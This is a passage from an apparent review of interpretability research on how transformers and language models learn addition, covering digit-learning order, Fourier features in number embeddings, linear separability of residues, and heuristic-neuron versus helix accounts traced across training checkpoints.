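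Random answers also make the training signal noisy, and that noise alone might have prevented learning. As a control, the researchers restored the correct thousands digit but removed it from the loss, so the network was not trained to predict it. The three lower digits again stayed at about 90% error, this time over 800,000 steps. Noise therefore cannot be the main reason, and training on the thousands digit must provide something the network needs to learn the lower digits.

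Randomizing other digits had less consistent effects. When the hundreds digit was random, a network that wrote answers backwards struggled to learn the tens and could not learn the units. A network that wrote them in the usual order could learn both but took about five times as long. When the tens digit was random, a network that wrote backwards could still learn the units. This last result is hard to reconcile with a strict chain in which the network must learn each digit before it can learn the next. But a carry out of the units sometimes changes the hundreds digit too, so the network may have had another reason to represent that carry.

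The experiment also does not show what the thousands digit contributes. The digit may lead the network to represent carries, as the researchers propose, or it may only train the attention heads to collect digits from all four numbers.

### A partial solution during the loss plateau

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) also discuss the importance of attention. They trained small transformers on several algorithmic tasks in which the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. During the plateau, the networks had often already solved the easiest part of the task, which in multi-digit addition was the final carry. The researchers used new examples at every step, so the delayed drop in loss is not grokking.

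They examined the plateau most closely in a related task, in which a network receives 16 numbers and adds each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The first output is a copy of the first number, and the network learned it early. For the other outputs, it had to learn which two numbers to attend to. The share of attention on the right positions rose well before the loss dropped.

The researchers then multiplied the attention on the right positions by ten during training, and the network learned sooner. When they reduced this attention, the network learned later. A network that started with fully trained attention weights had no significant plateau. Starting with a fully trained MLP layer or fully trained embeddings did not remove the plateau.

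So in that task, finding the right numbers takes longer than learning to add them. If the same is true of multi-digit addition, that would help explain why networks can't learn the lower digits without the thousands digit. A network gets better at predicting the thousands digit with each useful step in learning where to attend, but it doesn't improve on the units digit until it attends to the units of every operand.

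### What "shattered compositionality" means

Zhao and colleagues use the term "shattered compositionality" for cases where a network learns the parts of a task in reverse or in parallel rather than in the standard order. They apply it most strongly where the partly learned skills interfere with each other. Addition is a mild case by that standard, because the networks that added four numbers eventually learned all the digits and still got 95.2% of sums right when every column produced the largest possible carry.

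Interference was clearer in other tasks. One network compared two four-digit numbers and answered ">", "<" or "=". It first learned to compare the thousands digits, then got worse at pairs such as 9157 and 1157, apparently because it was starting to answer "=" when the other three digits matched. It later learned to do both. Another network, which sorted four numbers, sometimes swapped digits between them, producing numbers that were not in the question. It made this error in 6.6% of cases when two digit positions gave opposite orders, and in 3.6% when they gave the same order.

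The researchers suggest that language models may have similar weaknesses. They tested ten open models with up to nine billion parameters on word problems, and accuracy fell as the problems included more numbers to add. The models often left out or repeated a number. These mistakes resemble the sorting errors, but they are weak evidence for a shared cause because longer problems are also harder in other ways.

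### Why the studies find different orders

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found that networks trained to multiply two four-digit numbers learned the digits of the product in another order. They learned the outermost digits first and the middle ones last. The middle digits depend directly on the most pairs of input digits and involve the largest carries.

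| Networks | Task | Training data | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early one-layer transformers | Adding two five-digit numbers | New random sums | Varied, with the first two digits often first |
| Quirke and Barez | Adding two five-digit numbers | New sums with extra cascades | Leading digit first, and Base Add before carrying |
| Gopalani and Hu | Adding multi-digit numbers | New sums | Final carry first |
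| Zhao and colleagues | Adding four numbers from 0 to 999 | A million uniformly drawn sums | Highest digit to lowest |
| Satariyan and colleagues | Multiplying two four-digit numbers | Extra examples with many carries | Outer digits first, middle digits last |

The addition studies largely agree that networks learn the leading digit first. When two numbers are added, the highest column alone determines that digit unless the column adds up to 9, which happens in one sum in ten. The studies disagree mainly about the order in which networks learn the remaining digits.

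Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to add two numbers, and these again learned from the highest digit to the lowest, so the number of operands does not explain the difference. But their operands had at most three digits. Five-digit sums have more middle columns, all with much the same structure, so chance may have more influence on which of them a network learns first.

Output order is an even less likely explanation, since writing the answer backwards or scrambling it did not change the order of learning. Format can still affect whether a network learns to carry. The multiplication networks of Satariyan and colleagues got 89% of products right when a space separated the digits, but only 1% without spaces. The researchers suggest that each space gives the network a position where it can work out the next digit without also representing the previous one. But they ran the version without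 spaces only once and did not test addition.

The training data could matter more, because the proof that single digits are uninformative assumes uniformly drawn numbers. If most operands ended in 0, for example, a number ending in 7 would usually produce a sum ending in 7, and a network could start learning the units straight away. Extra cascades do not have this effect, because they make columns add up to 9 more often, but equally so for every digit of the first operand. That digit therefore still gives no information about the sum. However, the order varied in the early experiments, which used random sums.

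The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Quirke and Barez found that networks learn Base Add before carrying within one column, while Zhao and colleagues compared different columns. A network could learn the columns from the highest digit down and, within each column, learn to add before it learned to use the carry.

The varying order in the early experiments is still unexplained. Those experiments used one-layer networks, while Zhao and colleagues used six-layer networks and numbers of a different length. Training one-layer and six-layer networks on the same five-digit sums, with many random starts, would show which difference matters.

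## Where language models get their number representations

The small networks in the previous sections were trained only on sums, and they learned to represent numbers and add them at the same time. A language model's training text contains numbers mostly in prose, as prices, dates and quantities, and the model starts with a random vector for each number. Any addition circuit it develops has to use the information these vectors gain during training. For example, a neuron can respond to even numbers only if their vectors share something that the vectors of odd numbers lack. Learning these vectors may also be the slow part of learning to add, since Mallinar and colleagues found that a small network generalises with little delay when it gets suitable inputs from the start.

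### Waves in a pretrained model

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of held-out sums right. The task was ordinary addition, where sums don't wrap round as they do in modular addition, yet the model's number embeddings and output both contained strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

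For 15+93, waves with short periods raise the scores of all numbers that share a property with 108, such as being even or ending in 8. Waves with long periods raise the scores of numbers near 108 without picking out the exact one. Together they identify 108, because the nearest other numbers ending in 8 are 98 and 118. Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering waves out of the outputs of different layers, with the line between short and long periods at about 10.

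| Layers filtered | Accuracy without short periods | Accuracy without long periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 78.4% | 99.1% |
| MLP | 98.1% | 35.9% |
| Both | 27.1% | 5.9% |

The model's errors also fit this explanation. Without long periods in the MLP layers, the model was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short periods in the attention layers, its answers were off by less than 6.

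The researchers then trained the same network on the same sums from random weights. It reached 94.44% accuracy, its errors were often off by one, and it developed no clear waves. GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% from random weights. But when the researchers gave it a frozen, pretrained embedding table and trained everything else from random weights, it reached 100% in all five runs, so something in the table makes addition much easier to learn. The waves may not be the only cause, because the pretrained embeddings also group numbers by size.

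### Why a Fourier spike is not enough

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, asked where these waves come from and whether they are as informative as they look. There is a Fourier spike at period T when the wave with that period is stronger than waves of neighbouring frequencies. The researchers measured spikes across the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999, using the same kind of transform that Ding and colleagues used to follow circles. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined and in older word embeddings. The spikes even appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. Counting involves no learning, so a spike alone isn't evidence of learning.

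Fu and colleagues therefore tested a stricter property. The residue of n modulo T is the remainder when n is divided by T, so modulo 10 it is the last digit. Residues are linearly separable if a linear classifier can identify them from the embedding. Such a classifier gives each residue a score, which is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant, and picks the highest. The researchers tested the classifier on numbers it had not seen and reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

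κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Kappa, expressed as a percentage, is 0 for a classifier at chance and 100 for a perfect one. A kappa of 85 modulo 10 means the classifier got 86.5% of last digits right.

A simple construction shows why a spike does not imply separability. Write each number as n = r + 10m, where r is its last digit and m is the rest, so 37 has r = 7 and m = 3. Now give each number a one-entry embedding

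e(n) = Ar + Bm

where A and B are constants. The strength of the period-10 wave and its harmonics depends only on how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are. Every last digit occurs equally often with every m, so the term Bm adds the same amount to all ten averages and has no effect on the differences between them. The strength therefore depends on A alone. But B determines how widely numbers with the same last digit are spread, and so whether a classifier can tell the digits apart. With A = 5, two values of B give very different results.

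| n | r | m | e(n) when B = 0.03 | e(n) when B = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 7 | 3 | 35.09 | 128 |
| 38 | 8 | 3 | 40.09 | 133 |
| 41 | 1 | 4 | 5.12 | 129 |
| 47 | 7 | 4 | 35.12 | 159 |

When B is 0.03, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and no others do. When B is 31, numbers with all nine other endings lie between 37 and 47. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals and assign one digit to each, so it gets about 11% right, barely better than guessing. The period-10 wave is exactly as strong as before and still stands out, with about 2.6 times the power of neighbouring frequencies.

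Real embeddings have many entries, so a classifier can look for a direction in which the last digits differ a lot and everything else varies little. How well it can do depends on the largest value of

(vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v)

over all directions v. S_B describes how the class averages vary, and S_W describes how numbers vary within a class. The spectrum gives the total of S_B over all directions but not how it lines up with S_W.

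### The same text in different networks

To see whether this happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Each number from 0 to 999 was a single token. Their best transformer had a kappa of 96 for period 2 and 85 for period 10. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, scored at chance for every period. The LSTM had stronger waves than the transformer at period 10 and its harmonics, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class variation was about a hundred times smaller.

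The comparison is not perfectly even. The researchers trained the LSTM, which had 232 million parameters, with AdamW, a standard optimiser (an algorithm that updates a model's weights). The transformer scored 96 and 85 when trained with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out each update across directions. With AdamW, its kappa for period 10 was 72, so the optimiser explains only a small part of the gap.

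Giving the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's raised its kappa to 85 for period 2 and 39 for period 10. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to four made no difference. Two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, did nearly as well as the transformer. So attention is not necessary for separable residues, and the way information passes between layers matters a great deal.

In the transformer, the spikes and the probe's accuracy both rose smoothly from the start of pretraining, with no sign of grokking. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the varied text, which keeps providing new evidence about each number, whereas a small network is trained repeatedly on a fixed set of sums.

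### What the training text contributes

The next experiments kept the transformer and the Muon optimizer but removed different kinds of information from training. Two changes altered the numbers in the text, and the other two only limited which tokens the model could attend to.

| Change to training | What it removes | Kappa, period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | Some links between numbers | 77.2 |
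| At most 2 numbers per segment | Most links between numbers | 53.0 |
| 1 number per segment | All links between numbers | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Distant context | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | All but nearby context | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | All but a few neighbours | 47.4 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | All but the preceding token | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | Links between numbers and text | 28.8 |
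| Every number drawn at random | Everything except overall frequency | About 0 |

In the sentence "Mix 250 grams of flour with 2 eggs", for example, the random draw replaces 250 and 2 independently, and common numbers are more likely to be drawn than rare ones. The model can then learn only how common each number is. Its spikes were almost the same as the unaltered model's, but its residues were not separable at all. The frequencies of numbers are therefore enough to produce the spikes.

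Swapping replaces 250 and 2 with two numbers that appear one after the other in another document. The sequence of numbers is still realistic, but the numbers no longer relate to flour or eggs. Kappa fell by about two thirds, so much of the information about last digits comes from the words around a number.

Segmenting leaves the text unchanged but prevents tokens in one segment from attending to tokens in another. With one number per segment, the model could use "grams" when learning about 250 but could not relate 250 to 2. This model still scored higher than the one trained on the swapped version. Allowing eight numbers per segment recovered most of the loss. Some of this gain may come from longer context rather than links between numbers, because segments with more numbers are also longer.

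Shortening the attention window also leaves the text unchanged. Even when each token could attend only to the one before it, kappa was 40.6, and it rose steadily as the window got longer. These sources of information overlap, so the drops in the table can't be added up to give each source's share.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how text can produce waves. They start with word embeddings, which learn only from which words appear near each other. These embeddings approximately encode a table with an entry

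log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

for each pair of words i and j, where P_ij is the probability that they appear near each other, and P_i and P_j are their overall frequencies. For the months, this value depends mainly on how far apart they are, so March and May have about the same entry as June and August. The table is then circulant, like the matrices in the kernel experiments, and its main components are sines and cosines. The months therefore end up on a circle. Years have a beginning and an end, and they form a curve with ripples. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, such as those of musical chords.

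The representations of the months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words vary with the season, and they carry enough information to order the months. This resembles the result for models trained on text in which no segment contained two numbers.

However, distance alone probably doesn't explain periods of 2, 5 and 10. For months and years, the link between two items weakens exponentially with distance, which makes longer waves stronger but produces no spikes at particular short periods. The text must also contain something that depends on a number's last digit.

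In the transformer that Fu and colleagues trained, scores for remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance, while the score for modulo 4 reached a kappa of 35. Larger models can learn more of these remainders. Llama-3-8B scored 99.8 modulo 3 but was at chance modulo 7, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 84.4 modulo 7 and 92.0 modulo 9. The decimal system gives no obvious reason for a model to learn remainders modulo 7, and these scores are still unexplained.

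### Sums as a second source

Zhou and colleagues concluded that pretraining was crucial because the networks they trained only on sums developed no Fourier features. Fu and colleagues found that whether such networks develop these features depends on how the numbers are divided into tokens. They trained 300-million-parameter transformers from random weights on addition alone, with three digits per token. In one version the numbers had up to nine digits, and in the other every number and sum was below 1,000 and so was a single token.

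When long numbers are split into tokens of up to three digits, the network has to add modulo 1,000, just as it has to add modulo 10 when each token is one digit. In 2,700+1,800, the last tokens are 700 and 800, which add up to 1,500, so the network has to write 500 and carry 1. The network used the same table for input embeddings and output scores, so training on these sums acted directly on the embeddings. All the runs, with both Muon and AdamW, developed sharp spikes and nearly perfect separability modulo 2, 5 and 10, which all divide 1,000.

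When each sum is a single token, sums never wrap round, so the training data would be the same for addition modulo 1,000 or modulo 1,111 and favour no particular period. Training with Muon produced spikes at unrelated frequencies. With AdamW, one run generalised after a delay and the other never did. Accuracy on residues stayed near chance in all of these runs. The networks of Zhou and colleagues also had single-token sums, which probably explains why those trained from scratch developed no useful waves.

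Fu and colleagues confirmed the effect of tokenization by training on six-digit sums with two different tokenizations. The spikes and separable residues appeared when each token held three digits, but neither appeared when most six-digit numbers were single tokens.

The number system also affects which periods a network learns. Training on sums in base 15 made residues modulo 3, 5 and 15 separable, while training in base 16 produced scattered spikes and residues that could be classified no better than chance. The proposed explanation is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which applies to bases that split into coprime factors, as 10 does into 2 and 5 and 15 does into 3 and 5, but 16 does not. This explanation fits the results, but they cover only three bases.

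These experiments changed the input and output tokens together. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) varied them separately in small transformers that added three-digit numbers. Networks that wrote the answer one digit at a time, units first, learned reliably whether they read digits or whole numbers. Networks that wrote the whole answer as one token did not. At the "=" sign, linear probes could find only the units digit in the networks that wrote single digits, but all three digits in those that wrote the whole answer.

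Baeumel and colleagues conclude that learning depends on the output format and hardly at all on the input format. Their best checkpoints suggest that the input matters somewhat, since among networks with whole-number output, those with digit input got 98.9% of sums right and those with whole-number input got 85.3%. They did not look for Fourier spikes, but the importance of the output fits Fu and colleagues' explanation that the need to produce sums modulo 1,000 shapes the embeddings.

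The optimiser can affect the embeddings even when the task is explicitly modular. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 97. With AdamW, the embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies, as in the network of Nanda and colleagues. With Muon, they used all frequencies almost equally, although they had moved just as far from their starting values. AdamW updated the embeddings in every run and Muon updated only the hidden weights, so the difference must have come through the rest of the network. The result suggests that networks keep only a few frequencies partly because of the usual optimiser, though the measure is a coarse average and can't show whether single neurons still specialised in one frequency.

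### From number features to an adder

The LSTM and the frequency count both show that a spectrum with the right spikes is not evidence of a mechanism for addition. Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including those by Nanda and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from spectra. The criticism applies less to those two studies as a whole, because both also deleted particular frequencies and measured the effect on performance.

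Separable residues are better evidence than spikes, but they show only that the information is available. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested whether models use it. They fitted a combination of a straight line and circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 to the activity at the first operand's position in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model. They then ran the model on a different sum and patched in the fitted activity for the original operand. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activity and 3.1 for a polynomial with equally many terms. Removing the fitted directions hurt addition about as much as removing the operand's entire activity. The adder that Llama-3.1-8B shares between sums and calendar questions also uses periods 2, 5 and 10.

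However, models may not need waves in the embedding table to add accurately. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that reads a number's exact value from its embedding by assuming a wave pattern. The probe worked almost perfectly on most of the models tested but poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings hardly show the pattern. That model still got only 0.05% of additions wrong. It may build waves in later layers or add in some other way, but the probe can't show which.

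The same researchers found four numbers, 0, 4, 977 and 999, whose embeddings in a small Llama model did not fit the wave pattern. Adjusting these embeddings to fit it reduced the error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%. The test is small, but because it changes only the embeddings, it connects the pattern to addition more directly than a probe can.

Later layers can add to what the embedding table provides. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained circular probes on numbers written in digits and tested them on number words such as "twenty-two". At layer 14 of Llama 3 8B, the probes identified 68.6% of the number words. A model can therefore convert a number word into roughly the same format as a numeral, and an addition circuit in a middle layer may depend on this processing as much as on the embeddings.

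Fu and colleagues did not identify an addition circuit in their pretrained models, which were too small to do much arithmetic. They trained two of the models further on six-digit and nine-digit sums, and the one pretrained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one pretrained with random numbers. This is expected if separable residues help an addition circuit form. But random numbers also prevent a model from learning which numbers are larger and how numbers relate to words, and either of these gaps could slow it down. A more specific test would be to remove only the directions that separate the last digits, then measure how much longer the model takes to learn addition during the further training.

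## How arithmetic neurons accumulate during language-model pretraining

A language model pretrained on ordinary text learns number representations that contain waves, remainders and information about size. To add two numbers, the model has to combine their representations and raise the score of one answer. Two studies of fully trained models describe this step very differently. Nikankin and colleagues found a large set of neurons that each follow a simple rule, which they call a "bag of heuristics". Kantamneni and Tegmark found an algorithm that resembles the clock algorithm in small networks trained on modular addition. Of the two groups, only Nikankin and colleagues also tracked their neurons through pretraining, so the interpretation of their checkpoint results depends partly on how the two descriptions are related.

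### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues gave four language models bare prompts such as "226-68=", in which each number is one token. They patched the neurons in the middle and late MLP layers one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the answer. In Llama3-8B, they kept the 200 highest-ranked neurons (about 1.5%) in each of 16 layers and set the rest to their average activity. The resulting circuit remained highly faithful to the full model.

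For "226-68=", one neuron in the first MLP layer responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy information from the two numbers and the minus sign to the "=" position. In layer 24, a neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

This neuron favours 31 answers, so other neurons have to narrow them down. Suppose that a second neuron responds to even results, a third to results with 5 in the tens place and a fourth to results ending in 8, and that each neuron adds one point to every answer it favours.

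| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Tens digit 5 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The correct answer, 158, gets the highest score even though no neuron promotes that number alone. It would still score highest without the neuron for even results, because the neuron for results ending in 8 already promotes only even numbers. Without the tens-digit neuron, 158 would tie with 168.

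Arithmetic neurons follow rules about ranges, remainders, digit patterns and equal operands. Some respond to a single operand and mostly supply information to later layers, while others respond to the combination of operands and directly raise the scores of matching answers. To classify a neuron, the researchers compared the prompts covered by a rule with an equal number of prompts that activated the neuron most. If the two sets overlapped by at least 60%, they counted the neuron as following the rule. For rules about the result, they also considered how much the neuron raised the correct answer's score.

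This procedure classified 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator. That figure is generous, because a neuron can miss up to 40% of the prompts its rule covers, and the researchers wrote the rules after looking at what activated the neurons. Disabling neurons gave better evidence. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually lowered accuracy less on other prompts. In another test, disabling neurons from the rules that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number from rules that did not apply.

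Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the prompts it got right, although the researchers had expected errors to occur where too few rules applied. But the matching neurons on the prompts it got wrong together gave the right answer slightly less support, either because some failed to fire or because they raised the answer's score too little.

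### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the number representations and asked how a model could add with them. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The line and four circles that they fitted to each number a consist of nine functions:

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line and one circle together trace out a helix, like a coiled spring. The researchers use the same name for the version with four circles. Adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle and their positions along the line, as for 63+59:

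| Part of the helix | 63 | 59 | Sum | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 1/2 turn | 1/2 turn | 0 | Even |
| Period 5 | 3/5 turn | 4/5 turn | 2/5 turn | Remainder 2 when divided by 5 |
| Period 10 | 3/10 turn | 9/10 turn | 2/10 turn | Ends in 2 |
| Period 100 | 63/100 turn | 59/100 turn | 22/100 turn | Ends in 22 |
| Line | 63 | 59 | 122 | Close to 122 |

The line can distinguish 122 from 22, which the circles cannot. GPT-J could in principle add using the line alone, but preliminary tests suggest that it would be much less accurate, because its linear representation is noisy.

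In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two operands to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answers. At some layers, patching in a nine-term helix for a+b did more to restore the right answer than patching in the 27 main directions of variation in the activity. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the result does not come simply from having enough terms to fit anything.

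GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts with about 1% of its MLP neurons intact and the rest set to their averages. The inputs to these neurons rose and fell with a, b and a+b, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the inputs with waves and lines fitted to them preserved roughly 75% of the performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that layers 14 to 18 use the angle-addition identities, as the small modular networks do, but they could not isolate the multiplication those identities require, so the most important step in their account is unconfirmed. They also say that the clock may be only one of several methods a model uses. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer than in the other two models, perhaps because its MLP layers have a different design.

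### Two descriptions of the same neurons

A neuron that reads a wave can look like a neuron that follows a rule. Take a neuron that fires only when its input is positive, and suppose that for an answer s its input is

cos(2π(s − 8)/10) − 0.9

This is 0.1 when s ends in 8 and negative for every other last digit, so the neuron follows the rule "the result ends in 8". If its input is instead cos(2π(s − 65)/100) − 0.58, it fires when s is between 150 and 180, and also between 50 and 80 unless a linear term prevents this. The helix describes the neuron's input, and the heuristic describes when the neuron fires and which answers it supports.

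The two studies agree on much else. Both found that a few attention heads move the operands, that MLP layers do most of the computation, and that 1% to 1.5% of the neurons are enough for most of that computation. In GPT-J, Nikankin and colleagues found that a probe could first read the answer at around layer 17, where the other study found that the model finishes building the helix for the sum.

The bag-of-heuristics and clock accounts differ over whether the model computes the sum before the later neurons respond to it. In the bag-of-heuristics study, Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of independent rules. If the clock account is right, many of these neurons read the same representation of a+b, so an error in it would affect all of them. The patching results favour a shared representation, at least in GPT-J. The evidence is weaker for Llama, the model family that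 the bag-of-heuristics study focused on, although the adder that Feucht and colleagues traced in Llama-3.1-8B also uses periods of 2, 5 and 10.

The accounts therefore mostly describe one mechanism at two levels. Nikankin and colleagues are right that the model relies on many imperfect neurons, but those neurons could still implement an algorithm, since a clock algorithm run by several hundred noisy neurons would also get some sums wrong.

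### Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000

Nikankin and colleagues asked whether the heuristics had been the main mechanism throughout training or had replaced an earlier one. They analyzed 13 public checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. The checkpoints run from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000.

They first checked whether the final model's heuristic neurons already followed the same rules at earlier checkpoints, which was possible because a neuron keeps its place in the network throughout training. Some already did at an early checkpoint, and the share rose gradually until the end of training.

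Each earlier checkpoint also had heuristic neurons that were not in the final set. To find out how much these mattered, the researchers measured the circuit's faithfulness twice at each checkpoint, once with all its heuristic neurons and once with only those also present at the end. The neurons that lasted accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution on average, and the others gradually lost their role as training continued. Some of these may have only switched rules, since a neuron that moved from one range of results to another could count as both a loss and a gain.

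In the third test, the researchers looked for a competing mechanism. At each checkpoint, they took 50 prompts per operator that the model answered correctly and disabled, in each layer, 5, 10 or 25 neurons whose rules applied to the prompt. Accuracy fell much more than when they disabled randomly chosen heuristic neurons. With 25 disabled per layer, accuracy was close to zero at every checkpoint. If Pythia had contained a separate mechanism that could answer these prompts on its own, many of the answers should have stayed correct. The test is weaker evidence against an earlier mechanism that used the same neurons in another way.

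These results are good evidence that the bag of heuristics did not replace a different mechanism after step 23,000, but they provide little information about how it formed. The heuristic neurons were already necessary at the first checkpoint analyzed, so the bag of heuristics must have formed earlier, in the first 16% of training. The analysis covers only the later period, when an already working circuit gained some neurons and lost others.

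The fully trained Pythia-6.9B also got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right on these prompts, which used operands up to 300. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured 77.2% accuracy for the same model on sums of numbers below 100, with extra instructions in the prompt. The ablations covered only prompts the model had answered correctly, so they fairly test the mechanism behind those answers but don't show how the model came to solve new sums.

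Kantamneni and Tegmark studied only finished models, so how the helix developed over the same period is unknown. In Fu and colleagues' smaller transformer, remainders became steadily easier to separate from the start of pretraining, which suggests that the number representations also improve gradually. The number of heuristic neurons in Pythia could therefore have grown partly because their input waves became cleaner, bringing more neurons over the 60% threshold.

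### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

Another checkpoint study comes from Li and Subramani, who tested two properties of circuits. A circuit is consistent if largely the same parts matter for different examples of a task, and specific if disabling it harms its own task more than others. For each example, they scored every part of the model by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared for at least half of the examples. They measured consistency as the average of

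|S ∩ C| / |C|

where C is the circuit for one example and S is the circuit for the task. The table gives the results for six tasks in five finished models, with one figure for each of two scoring methods.

| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Extra damage from disabling the task's own circuit | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

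Circuits of neurons are therefore more specific than circuits of whole heads and layers, but less consistent from one addition to the next. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the circuit for a single addition contained about 22,900 neurons, but only about 900 appeared in the circuits for at least half of the additions.

A bag of heuristics would produce low consistency. The prompts 47+63 and 12+25 satisfy different rules about ranges and last digits, so different neurons should matter for them. But low consistency isn't strong evidence for a bag of heuristics, because most of the other tasks were about as inconsistent. It also doesn't contradict the finding that 200 neurons per layer are enough in Llama3-8B, since Nikankin and colleagues chose those neurons by their average effect over many prompts.

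Larger components were generally not specific to one task, but addition was an exception. Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and disabled only the heads and layers that were in the addition circuit but not the other task's. This removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, disabling the exclusive components either reduced accuracy about as much on other tasks as on the task itself or had little effect. Addition may depend on some parts that the other tasks do not need, even though most of its circuit is shared.

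The circuit researchers find depends heavily on the scoring method. For the same task, two methods found circuits that overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with whole heads and layers as the units. Circuits that the better-established method found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A change in a circuit between checkpoints is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers used the same method and units throughout.

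### OLMo-2-1B and the limits of ablation

Li and Subramani applied the first of these scoring methods to ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.2 billion parameters. Eight came from the first stage of pretraining, which covers about four trillion tokens. The other two came from the end of second-stage runs on 51 billion tokens of curated data, with a falling learning rate. They scored whole attention heads and MLP layers, of which the model has only 272.

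Circuits were most consistent across examples within the first 32 billion tokens, when 44% to 67% of a typical example's circuit, depending on the task, recurred in at least 95% of the examples. This share then fell, mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens, and for addition it stayed between 7% and 19% for the rest of the first stage.

The model could not yet add, so this decline can't be the breakdown of an addition circuit. The model's accuracy on two-digit addition was near chance for most of the first stage and rose from 2% to 37% only in the second-stage runs. The early consistency more likely came from components that matter for any prompt, such as those that keep the output in a sensible form, so a consistent circuit doesn't show that the ability has formed.

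Low accuracy also makes the ablations less informative. If a model gets 2% of sums right, disabling its addition circuit can lower accuracy by at most two points. When the model improves, the control of removing random components becomes a problem, because the model has so few components that losing even a handful lowers accuracy substantially. The results were clearest for the task of completing a sentence with the right name, as in Wang and colleagues' example of Mary and John. For that task, a larger circuit of 30% of the components was clearly necessary from nine billion tokens until the end of the first stage, but much less necessary after training on the curated data.

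The Pythia and OLMo studies are compatible because the Pythia study followed single neurons in a model that could already answer some sums, while the OLMo study followed large components in a smaller model that mostly could not. Measuring how an ablation changes the probability of the right answer, instead of whether the model gives it, might reveal a circuit in OLMo-2-1B before its accuracy rises.

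### Learning the steps before the sums

Training a small model on nothing but arithmetic makes the early stages easier to see. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained an 86-million-parameter model from random weights on 90,000 worked problems in Indonesian. The problems used the four basic operations on numbers of up to three digits and made up less than 5% of all such problems. The solutions followed GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that works from left to right. For 37+48, it adds the tens digits, 3 and 4, to get 7. It then adds the ones digits, 7 and 8, to get 15, appends the 5 and carries the 1 back to the tens, which gives 85.

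The researchers describe three phases:

1. The loss fell steeply while the model learned the language of the solutions. It answered fewer than 10% of the test problems correctly.
2. The loss fell more slowly, and accuracy rose to about 60%.
3. Progress slowed again as the model approached its final accuracy of over 80%.

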